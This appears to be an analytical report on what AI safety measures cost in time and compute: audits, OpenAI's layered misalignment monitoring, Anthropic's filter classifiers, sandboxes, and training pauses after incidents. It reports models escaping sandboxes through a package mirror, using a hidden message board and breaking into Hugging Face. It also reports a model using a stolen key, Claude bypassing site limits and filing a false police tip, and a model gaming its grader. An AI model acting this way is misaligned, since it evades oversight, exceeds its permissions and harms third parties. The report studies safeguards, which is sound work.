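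Approvals may also become more important as AI writes more code. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, found that greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but more failures and unplanned repairs. If AI increased both the number of changes and the need to check them, a board that meets every two weeks would delay more work.

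### The extra work in reliable software

Software engineers have estimated how much extra work it takes to build a product carefully, not counting any wait for outside approval. In 2000 Barry Boehm and colleagues published COCOMO II, a model that estimates the effort a software project needs from the size of the program, then multiplies that estimate by factors such as those for the team's experience and the reliability required. They set these factors by combining data from 161 projects with expert judgement.

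The model's reliability factor depends on the harm a failure could do. The last column converts each factor into calendar time using COCOMO II's scheduling formula, in which time grows roughly as effort to the power of 0.32.

| Worst result of a failure | Effort multiplier | Change in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Slight inconvenience | 0.82 | 6% shorter |
| Small losses, easy to recover | 0.92 | 3% shorter |
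| Moderate losses, easy to recover | 1.00 | None |
| Large financial loss | 1.10 | 3% longer |
| Risk to human life | 1.26 | 8% longer |

In the model, software whose failure could kill someone takes 26% more effort than typical software but only about 8% more time, because bigger projects get bigger teams. In the 40-week project described earlier, 8% is about three weeks. If a fixed team had to do all the extra work, the delay would be closer to 26%, or ten weeks. The delay therefore depends more on whether the company can add staff than on the exact multiplier.

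These figures are engineering estimates from conventional projects that are now more than 25 years old. Much of the calendar time in AI development is spent waiting for chips to finish experiments, and more careful programming would not lengthen that wait. The standard model also has no separate factor for security. Its multipliers are most useful for checking claims that careful engineering alone would double development time. A delay that long would have to come mostly from something else, such as lost tools, computing limits or waiting for approval.

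### Waiting for a government security authorisation

US government agencies generally need a security authorisation before they can use a cloud service. The FedRAMP programme lets agencies reuse one another's authorisations, so a service doesn't have to start again with each agency. In March 2025 the programme launched FedRAMP 20x, a reform that replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks.

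Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports an estimate by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, that after the launch authorisation took about five weeks. The average the year before was more than a year. GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP had completed 114 authorisations by July of fiscal 2025, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that it had completed 49 in all of fiscal 2024.

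The fall from a year to five weeks probably exaggerates the effect of the new automated checks. FedRAMP (2025) says in a blog post that reviews of agency authorisations, the older route, typically take under five weeks. The first pilot authorisations under 20x came only in July. In an earlier post about the older route, FedRAMP reported 30 days or less "from submission to authorization". Before submitting, a company spends months preparing its system and paying an outside assessor to test it. If the old average included some of that preparation, the two figures measure different things.

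Much of the improvement may have come from clearing the queue. Under an earlier system, a joint board of government departments reviewed the services of only about three providers a quarter because it lacked resources, according to ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP*, a think-tank report. The board aimed to finish each authorisation within six months. The wait before a review starts is roughly

wait = number of services ahead ÷ number completed per week

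Under the joint board, a new service with 15 others ahead of it would have waited about 15 months before a review of up to six months began, so more than two thirds of the total time would have been spent in the queue. By July 2025 FedRAMP had authorised more than 100 services in six months. At that rate, a queue of 15 would clear in about four weeks. A reform that increases the number of cases handled can therefore greatly reduce delays, even if each review takes as long as before.

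The calculation shows only the scale of the effect, because these figures compare different review routes and the joint board chose which services to prioritise instead of taking them in order. Published averages don't separate time spent waiting from time spent checking. To separate them, an evaluator would need the dates when each company submitted its evidence, a reviewer opened it, the reviewer asked for changes and the decision came.

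The figures also leave out companies that couldn't enter the queue. The older route usually required an agency to sponsor the service, and many companies couldn't find a sponsor. FedRAMP was still proposing ways to clear some of the backlog in 2026, as Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process* describes. One proposal would let companies without a sponsor apply if they submitted complete evidence by 16 December.

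The cost of authorisation is harder to determine. The congressional auditor GAO found estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars and recommended that the government make agencies track their costs consistently. Faster authorisation also doesn't show that the checks are just as good. Testing that would require comparing the rates of security breaches among services authorised before and after the reform.

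### The outside auditors of six AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the agreement, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees all of this.

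This arrangement does not require companies to wait for the auditor's approval of a model. As Stan points out, the companies also have no deadline for the auditors to finish. These audits should take little time from research. If 20 people in a company of 1,000 researchers spent two weeks a year answering the auditor's questions and fixing whatever the auditor found, that would take less than 0.1% of the researchers' time.

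The auditors may have little to assess at first, because the companies agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works, rather than spend the first weeks of the audit doing so.

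The delay could be much longer if companies or governments later required an auditor to approve every frontier model. The delay would then depend heavily on the number of qualified auditors. Suppose one audit team serves all six companies, each company finishes a model every ten weeks, and finished models arrive at random. If each check takes one week, the team is busy 60% of the time and a model waits about four working days for its check to start. If each check takes a week and a half, the team is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to nearly seven weeks. Adding a second team would cut that wait to about a day.

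| Audit teams | Length of check | Average wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 week | 0.75 weeks | 1.75 weeks |
| One | 1.5 weeks | 6.75 weeks | 8.25 weeks |
| Two | 1.5 weeks | About 0.2 weeks | About 1.7 weeks |

Real waits could be longer because rivals often release models at about the same time. Waits would be shorter if each company had its own auditor or if auditors followed a model through training. Anthropic's 24-hour review was quick partly because the staff were ready when the model arrived and ran their checks in parallel.

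The stage at which approval is required matters just as much. An eight-week wait before public release might not delay research at all, but the same wait before internal use would delay it by nearly three weeks if the new model made research 50% faster. An auditor could avoid most of that delay by approving the company's rules for internal use in advance and checking afterwards that staff followed them. The auditor could then require approval before use only for models much more capable than the last one.

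## Monitoring models while they run

Monitoring uses computing power for as long as a model runs, whereas approvals delay it only once. In the best published figure, from August 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Filters that detect only dangerous requests use much less. Neither overhead figure includes the staff who deal with alerts or the work that stops while they investigate.

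### OpenAI's monitoring stages

OpenAI's system starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They need very little computing power because they reuse numbers the model has already calculated. When a detector flags something, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour. They use more computing power when the concern looks more serious.

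In the last step, the system pages staff on the safety, security and research teams if the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI promised to publish more detail, and on 29 October it released *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which divides the automated part of its monitoring into four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. These tests and audits take staff time and computing power, which a figure for monitoring overhead may not include.

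### What the 20% is a share of

The 20% is a share of the computing power used for monitored inference, which is running a model to produce output. It doesn't apply to pre-training, which produces no actions to monitor. In reinforcement learning, it applies only to the model's attempts at tasks. If those attempts take 70% of a run's computing power, monitoring adds 14% to the run's total.

In its August announcement, OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, as The Next Web pointed out, so outsiders can't work out the overhead for the whole company. If monitored inference made up a quarter of research computing, monitoring would add 5% to it. The section "Turning the costs into months of delay" covers how much that would slow development. OpenAI also left out the calculation behind the 20% figure, the number of alerts and the staff time they took. The 20% figure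 is probably sound, because the company can record how much computing its monitors use, but it is at best an engineering estimate that nobody outside can check.

OpenAI added that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, without explaining why. A simple formula suggests one reason:

overhead = d + f × r

where d is the cost of the detectors, f is the share of the work they pass on, and r is the cost of investigating a piece of work. Both costs are relative to the cost of producing the work. Suppose the detectors cost almost nothing and an investigation costs twice as much as the original work. If the detectors pass on 10% of the work, the overhead is 20%. For mathematics problems they might pass on only 1%, which makes the overhead 2%. In a cybersecurity evaluation the model is supposed to look for security flaws, so much of its normal behaviour looks suspicious.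 If the detectors pass on 40% of that work, the overhead reaches 80%.

The percentage also depends on the size of the monitored model. An investigator that adds 10% to the cost of running a large model could double the cost of running a small one.

### Coverage before and after Astra's release

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on frontier models that staff used internally and on reinforcement learning runs for those models. In summer 2026 it extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, during a slowdown that included a two-week training pause (see "Adding security early or stopping work to add it later"). After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it added all other uses of Astra with tools, according to its announcement. The Next Web described this as all use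 of Astra.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it extended the monitoring to customers who use the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this came "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. In August, a spokesperson had said that the 20% reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. The spokesperson made that promise before the extension, so it may not cover the added compute.

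The customer system runs alongside the agent's work, so customers don't wait for it, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the system intervenes. When it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. Users of some products can then review what happened and decide whether to resume. Other conversations, including those held through OpenAI's interface for programmers, can't continue once stopped.

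OpenAI left out one older programming interface because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time through it. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models OpenAI released later in September, have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. The new customer monitoring therefore appears to apply only to OpenAI's most capable model, which limits the total cost of the monitoring. The monitoring slows research only if it uses chips meant for research.

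### Filters for dangerous requests

Filters are narrower in scope than OpenAI's monitoring. They block questions and answers about a few subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, and must act before the user sees the answer. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which one classifier checked each question and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of real user requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. With them, the system refused more than 95% of test attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without them.

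A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions:

| Version | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier checks everything and a larger one checks what it flags | 27.8 | 0.036% |
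| A probe inside the model checks everything and a larger classifier checks what it flags | 3.5 | 0.050% |

They recommend the last version for everyday use and measured its refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The 3.5 in the table means 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead, not 3.5% of the cost of running the model. If the previous generation added 23.7% to that cost, the new version adds about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the 2025 and 2026 papers used different models. The paper's headline claim of a 40-fold reduction uses the most expensive version as its baseline, and the reduction from the previous generation is about 29-fold.

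The new design accounts for only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% between the two papers, because the previous generation had already reached 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues tested it. The version with the probe also refused slightly more requests than the two versions before it. All these figures include correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower.

Few users ask about viruses, but a biologist may do so all day and run into filters much more often than the average user. In tests by SecureBio that OpenAI reported, Astra with its safeguards answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99%. Astra therefore wrongly refused nearly five times as many, though it also refused more of the harmful ones. These refusals affect customers far more than AI developers, whose research rarely involves pathogens.

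In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that bioweapon classifiers account for close to 5% of total inference costs in some models. He didn't name the models or give a calculation. His figure may be lower than the 23.7% partly because the same classifier adds proportionally less to the cost of a larger model.

Amodei worries that companies will compete by removing their classifiers to save money. A company could gain a real price advantage by saving 5%, but hardly any by saving 0.8%. Making a safeguard cheaper can therefore do as much to keep it in place as a company's promise to keep it.

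### How the filters became cheaper

Most of the saving comes from the probe. An ordinary classifier is a separate language model that has to process the whole conversation. A probe takes numbers that the main model already calculates, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the text looks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, some 20,000 times as many.

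The formula for OpenAI's overhead also explains this saving. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the smaller one takes a third of a unit. In the version with two classifiers, the smaller one checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to the larger one, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, so the total falls to about 0.055. This is an eightfold reduction, the same as Cunningham and colleagues report.

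The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the cost of the version that used it. Each check was cheap, but the classifier had to check everything. A company that wants to reduce its monitoring costs should therefore look first at the checks that run on all its traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues got some of the saving by switching the larger classifier to a newer, better-optimised model. This change was separate from the two-stage design and alone cut the larger classifier's cost to a third.

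The cheaper system doesn't seem to offer weaker protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. That is about a quarter of the earlier rate, but with only one weakness found, the difference could be due to chance.

Probes require set-up work that separate classifiers may not. Each model represents information differently, so OpenAI trains and tunes its internal detectors separately for each one. Waiting until a model is finished to prepare its detectors could delay the release. As with outside testing, starting on an earlier checkpoint would avoid most of that delay.

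OpenAI's 20% overhead may not fall as quickly as the overhead from Anthropic's filters did. OpenAI's system already starts with internal detectors that use little compute, so most of its overhead probably comes from the investigators. Their task is also harder than a filter's, because whether an action is authorised can depend on an instruction the user gave hours earlier. OpenAI could still reduce the overhead by passing less work to the investigators or by training smaller ones.

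### False alarms and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI simulated Astra on 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks, and the results give a realistic starting point for estimating how much work alerts would create. The monitor graded each case of apparent misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave 34 tasks a grade of 3 or above, about one in 1,600, and another 13.62% a grade of 1 or 2.

If a company's agents carry out 200,000 such tasks a day and every flag of grade 3 or above pages someone, staff will receive about 125 alerts a day. At 20 minutes each, resolving them would take about 42 hours of staff time a day. Having people review the flags of grades 1 and 2 as well would add more than 27,000 cases a day, enough work for over 1,100 people. The automated investigators use a lot of computing power, but the staff time they save far outweighs it.

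The example overstates the time wasted because it treats every flag as a false alarm, and some would be correct. In one simulated case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission. OpenAI reports that its monitor has given the top grade, 4, only by mistake or in staged tests.

The 30-minute rule makes delays in reviewing alerts more disruptive. The table is based on the assumptions that the 30 minutes include any wait for a free reviewer and that any alert not cleared in time leads to a pause. It uses the same queueing model as the earlier example of shared internet terminals, with alerts arriving day and night.

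| Reviewers on duty | Average review | Average wait | Pauses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 minutes | About an hour | 90 |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 39 |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 30 |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 |

With two reviewers, most pauses happen because nobody looked at the alert in time. Adding a third reviewer prevents more than half of these pauses, but adding a fourth helps much less, because the remaining cases take more than 30 minutes to resolve however quickly someone starts. Halving the review time works better than doubling the number of reviewers. An automated investigator could halve it by giving the reviewer a clear account of what happened and the evidence.

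Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes at least four people, so keeping two on duty takes eight or nine. OpenAI pages three teams, and if someone from each team worked on every alert, it would need about three times as many people, some of them taken from research.

### When staff time costs more than computing

Suppose each task uses $2 of computing power and a reviewer costs $150 an hour. Monitoring at 20% adds 40 cents of computing per task. The 125 daily alerts cost about $6,250 in staff time, or roughly three cents per task, so the computing for monitoring costs about 13 times as much as the staff time. Staff time becomes the larger cost if alerts are more than 13 times as frequent, or if tasks are short enough to use less than about 15 cents of computing each. A poorly tuned detector could easily raise the number of alerts that much in its first weeks.

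Pauses can delay development more than either, depending on what stops. If an alert stops one coding task, the other 199,999 continue. But stopping a large reinforcement learning run for two hours a day takes up 8% of its time and adds about two and a half days to four weeks of training. Three such pauses a day would take up a quarter of the run's time, more than the 20% overhead for monitoring. A company can reduce the loss by designing its training system to set aside the suspicious task and continue with the rest.

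Anthropic's figures for its own agents suggest that reviewing can take much less staff time. Its review of finished work passed about 50 transcripts a week to people, as "How to measure a slowdown" described. If each takes an hour to read, that is slightly more than one full-time job. The comparison is imperfect because staff reviewing finished work don't have to decide within 30 minutes whether to stop an agent.

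### Replacing permission requests with a sandbox

A safeguard can also save time if it replaces a slower one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, originally asked the user for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The requests interrupted people but didn't protect them very well.

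Anthropic then added a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. Inside it, Claude Code can read files and change those in the project folder, but by default it can't reach the network. Because the sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do, Claude Code no longer needs to ask permission for most actions, and permission requests fell by 84%.

That figure counts requests, and Anthropic didn't report how much time the change saved. If a developer used to answer 50 requests a day and spent 15 seconds on each, the sandbox would save about ten minutes, or 2% of an eight-hour day. It could save the agent far more time. If the agent used to wait an average of three minutes for each answer, its idle time would fall from two and a half hours a day to 24 minutes. This matters most for long tasks that run while the developer is in a meeting or asleep.

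The sandbox saves time for a team that used to approve every action its agents took. If the team already let its agents do anything without asking, the sandbox saves no time and may slow the team down when an agent needs a website that it blocks.

Stricter isolation adds more overhead. For Claude Cowork, an assistant for office workers, Anthropic used a full virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) because many of its users can't judge whether a command is safe. The virtual machine takes longer to start than Claude Code's sandbox, and at first the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic fixed this by moving the part that interacts with the user outside the virtual machine and keeping the part that runs code inside it.

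Automated monitoring can replace some of the remaining human approvals. Claude Code has an automatic mode that approves safer actions and catches roughly 83% of cases in which the agent oversteps its task. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. An AI company could use the same combination of sandbox and automated checks for its research agents, and keep human approval for the most sensitive actions.

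## Adding security early or stopping work to add it later

A company can put most safety and security practices in place while other work continues. If it waits too long, it may have to stop work to add them in a hurry. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026 after its models broke into another company's systems, and the stoppage delayed its newest model, Astra, by roughly two to six and a half weeks. Preparing earlier would probably have avoided part of that delay, but early preparation takes engineers away from research and may protect against the wrong threats.

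### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the break-in developed over two months. The models worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but they could download software packages from an internal mirror. They found flaws in the mirror's software and used the mirror to leave messages for one another and send requests to the internet. In July, during a difficult test of hacking skills, they used this route to look for answers online and broke into Hugging Face.

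| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the hidden message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after the mirror fails; they later rebuild it and tests resume |
| 11 July | Models run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the activity, and it starts stopping the tests |
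| 7 August | OpenAI finds that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week training pause, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the held run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access over the following days |

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

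The finding about Astra on 7 August gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company's framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold. OpenAI now required its strictest isolation for all work involving Astra and for other cyber work. On 18 August, engineers still had to move many Astra workloads to the new environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Other research and product work continued.

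### How long the pause delayed OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that a spokesperson said Astra's release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", which implies at least two. OpenAI had not released Astra when it discovered the break-in on 19 July, so the stoppage can't have delayed the release by more than the 46 days between then and 3 September.

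The held run matters more for the pace of development because it was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held its larger runs for longer than the two-week pause. The delay to the largest run was probably more than two weeks, and at most the 40 days from 19 July to 28 August. It could be shorter if OpenAI had planned to start the run only in August. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

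Both ranges are engineering estimates from recorded dates. A delay of two to six weeks would add 5% to 15% to the 40-week project described earlier. If a company had to stop like this once every two years, it would lose about 2% to 6% of its time, comparable to a small permanent overhead.

The computing used for the investigation was a much smaller burden. The outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million equals seven to 26 hours of OpenAI's research computing at its 2024 spending rate. Staff time probably mattered more, since OpenAI moved people to security, safety and alignment work. It did not publish how many.

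### Whether earlier safeguards would have avoided it

OpenAI already had many of the safeguards that could have stopped the break-in, but its monitoring did not cover the tests in which the break-in happened. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring on records of the incident and found that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

Extending the monitoring to those tests might have slowed research very little. Suppose the tests used 5% of OpenAI's research computing. The monitoring has an overhead of about 20%, so covering them would use another 1%. Even if that made research 1% slower, the delay would take nearly four years to add up to two weeks.

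This comparison favours early monitoring too strongly, for two reasons. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the monitor it had in July might have missed more. And some of the slowdown would have happened even if other models hadn't attacked anyone, because Astra's hacking skills called for stronger protection.

An easier opportunity came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board. The people handling the July outage didn't know about this sighting. They rebuilt the mirror, which happened to erase the messages, but the models had built a new board by 8 July. A clear rule for reporting such behaviour would have taken almost no research time and could have given OpenAI six weeks' warning.

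### Anthropic's pauses and its internet suspension

Anthropic started a large security effort in April 2026, before any of these incidents came to light. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

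If the 150 engineers spent 12 weeks on this, they did about 35 person-years of work. Most of the lost output was in products, so it delayed research less than one would expect from that total. Anthropic did not say how many researchers moved, and that number matters more for development speed.

Anthropic had tightened access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. On 23 July Anthropic began checking its records, found that Claude might have reached the internet during cyber tests, and stopped all such tests the same day. It later confirmed three incidents in which models had entered real systems from an outside company's test environment, where someone had left the internet connection open by mistake.

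In mid-August, Anthropic was still arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still awaiting human review and others were awaiting an updated monitor.

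Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the two companies' pauses but thought that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A pause can therefore delay development without adding much protection if the company doesn't use the time to build those controls.

In October Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. In one July case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved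 killing.

A company can suspend internet access in a day, but tests of agents that use the web then have to wait for realistic substitutes for live websites. If engineers need three months to build enough imitation websites, a company that starts building them after the suspension loses three months of those tests, while one that already has them can continue testing. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much its suspension slowed its work.

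### Catching faults during training

Anthropic also stopped some work in early 2026 to improve its training, with more encouraging results. In February, its staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to fool the system that graded it. They went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, fixed the tasks that had encouraged this, and continued training. Three days is about 11% of a four-week reinforcement learning run. If they had found the fault at the end, they might have had to repeat far more of the run.

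In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Training could continue, but staff had to check and certify tasks before using them in new runs. They found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including faults that let a model earn rewards by cheating.

To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment concentrated the worst tasks in one run, so it probably exaggerates the effect of leaving a few of them in a normal mix. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a month of checking prevented worse incidents and the longer stoppages that would have followed.

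### The shutdown of Los Alamos

An older case of a research organisation stopping work is documented in much more detail. On 16 July 2004 the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains US nuclear weapons, suspended nearly all the lab's operations. Two classified computer disks seemed to be missing, and a laser had partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection.

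The missing disks had never existed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that two employees had signed an inventory sheet without doing an inventory, and that the laboratory thought it might otherwise have solved the mystery quickly. During the shutdown, the laboratory moved its classified disks and drives into 20 central stores, where security specialists counted them every day. If those stores had existed beforehand, a count would probably have shown within a day or so that no disks were missing, though the laser accident and the laboratory's worsening safety record might still have led to a shutdown.

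The laboratory reopened in stages. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) divides its work into 384 activities:

| Level of risk | Activities | When almost all resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as office work | 341 | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | Late August to November 2004 |
| High, such as work with nuclear materials | 18 | October 2004 to February 2005 |

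The shutdown lasted about seven months, but the average activity stopped for only about five weeks, assuming each group resumed around the middle of its restart period and low-risk work took four weeks to resume. The high-risk experiments mattered most to the weapons programmes and took longest to restart. OpenAI recovered in a similar order, restoring limited code execution fairly quickly and the largest training run much later.

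The shutdown seems to have delayed final results less than its length suggests. Many programmes moved important interim deadlines, but the nuclear weapons programme changed only one major delivery date. The programmes' managers said almost all of them had caught up by the end of September 2005. They did this partly by leaving scientists less time to analyse tests and fix unexpected problems, which made later delays more likely. An AI developer has less time to catch up this way, because its projects last months and the weapons programmes last years.

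### The two estimates of what it cost

The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the government agency that oversees the laboratory, estimated that it cost up to $370 million.

The figures differ mainly because the laboratory and the NNSA used different methods to count the cost of staff who had returned to some of their work. GAO gives the example of a unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and normally spend 40% of their time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory counted $6,000 a day as a cost of the shutdown. When only the high-risk work was still stopped, it counted $1,000 a day. The NNSA counted the full $10,000 a day until all the work had resumed.

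Unlike the laboratory, the NNSA counted the time of managers and administrators who were back at work while the teams they supported were still idle. Including that time would have raised the laboratory's figure to about $155 million. The NNSA also counted critical work that had never stopped, and it described its own figure as an upper bound.

Nobody could work out the true cost, because the laboratory had not asked staff to record their time on the shutdown separately. By December 2004 it estimated that reconstructing those records just from October onwards would take more than 16,000 hours and $1.6 million, and would probably be no more accurate. GAO found that the laboratory's figures for idle time could be too low, because some scientists had used the time to write papers or catch up on less important work, which made low-risk work look like a larger part of their normal job than it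 was. Neither estimate explicitly included the cost of later programme delays or of fixing 3,047 less urgent problems after work resumed.

An AI company measuring a pause would face the same choice. Suppose 80 of its 100 research workloads resume after two weeks and the other 20 after six. Averaging across workloads gives a stoppage of 2.8 weeks, while counting everything as stopped until the last workload resumes gives six. If the next model depends on one of the last 20, its development could be delayed by the full six weeks. A company could avoid much of the uncertainty by recording when each workload stops and restarts and which staff worked on the recovery. GAO recommended that contractors set up a similar system to track the costs of any future shutdown.

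### Preparing for SL5

Software safeguards such as monitoring can take weeks to add, but buildings and specialised hardware can take years. The first version of the SL5 standard, published in May 2026, therefore concentrates on facilities, hardware and the skills needed to run them. The standard argues that companies cannot add these at short notice and need to start now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

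The standard was written by people who work with the SL5 Task Force, a project that brings together AI companies, security specialists and government. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets a goal of being able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nobody has tested whether that is achievable.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a national programme along these lines. It argues that having the option of stronger security doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use the new tools until they become necessary. Its proposal includes small secure facilities that could run finished models but not pre-train new ones. Engineers would use them to test the technology, and in an emergency they could house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-size facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars.

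Karnofsky's argument about a pause shows why preparing early could save time. If SL5 takes two years from scratch and the need arises without warning, an unprepared company must wait two years. Preparing so that it can activate SL5 in four and a half months, the middle of the Task Force's range, would save 19.5 months.

IFP's claim is strongest for work done by outside builders or government agencies, because that work takes few people away from research. It is weaker for changes to a company's own software, since the engineers who understand that software are often the ones doing research. IFP also warns that a company that invests heavily in security would fall behind rivals that don't, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preparation doesn't slow development. Government funding would remove some of that disadvantage but wouldn't produce more engineers who know the company's systems.

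### The wrong threats and scarce engineers

Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports both objections to early preparation. Its effort took researchers away from model development and did not cover the outside test environments where the incidents happened. Facilities designed to protect model weights from spies would not have helped either, because the tests ran on another company's systems.

These objections make preparation less valuable, but they don't necessarily make it a bad investment. Preparation for SL5 saves time on average when

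p × u × 19.5 > 24 × r

where p is the chance that the company will need SL5, u is the share of the possible saving it actually gets, and r is the share of research effort it diverts over two years of preparation. The figures 19.5 and 24 are in months. The formula treats a 10% loss of research effort as a 10% slowdown, which is probably too pessimistic for most staff.

| Research effort diverted | Delay from preparing | Chance of need at which it pays, if all the work is useful | Same, if half the saving is lost |
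|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 months | 4% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 12% | 25% |
| 20% | 4.8 months | 25% | 49% |

A company that diverts 3% of its research effort should therefore prepare even if it thinks SL5 will probably never be necessary. If it diverts 20%, the case for preparing depends much more on predicting the right threats. These results assume that building SL5 from scratch would realistically take two years, which is only expert judgement.

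They also assume that the company would stop and wait for the protection. Anthropic has dropped its promise to do so, and a company that would carry on without the protection has no pause to avoid, so preparing early saves it no development time. It would still get the protection sooner, which may be worth more than the time.

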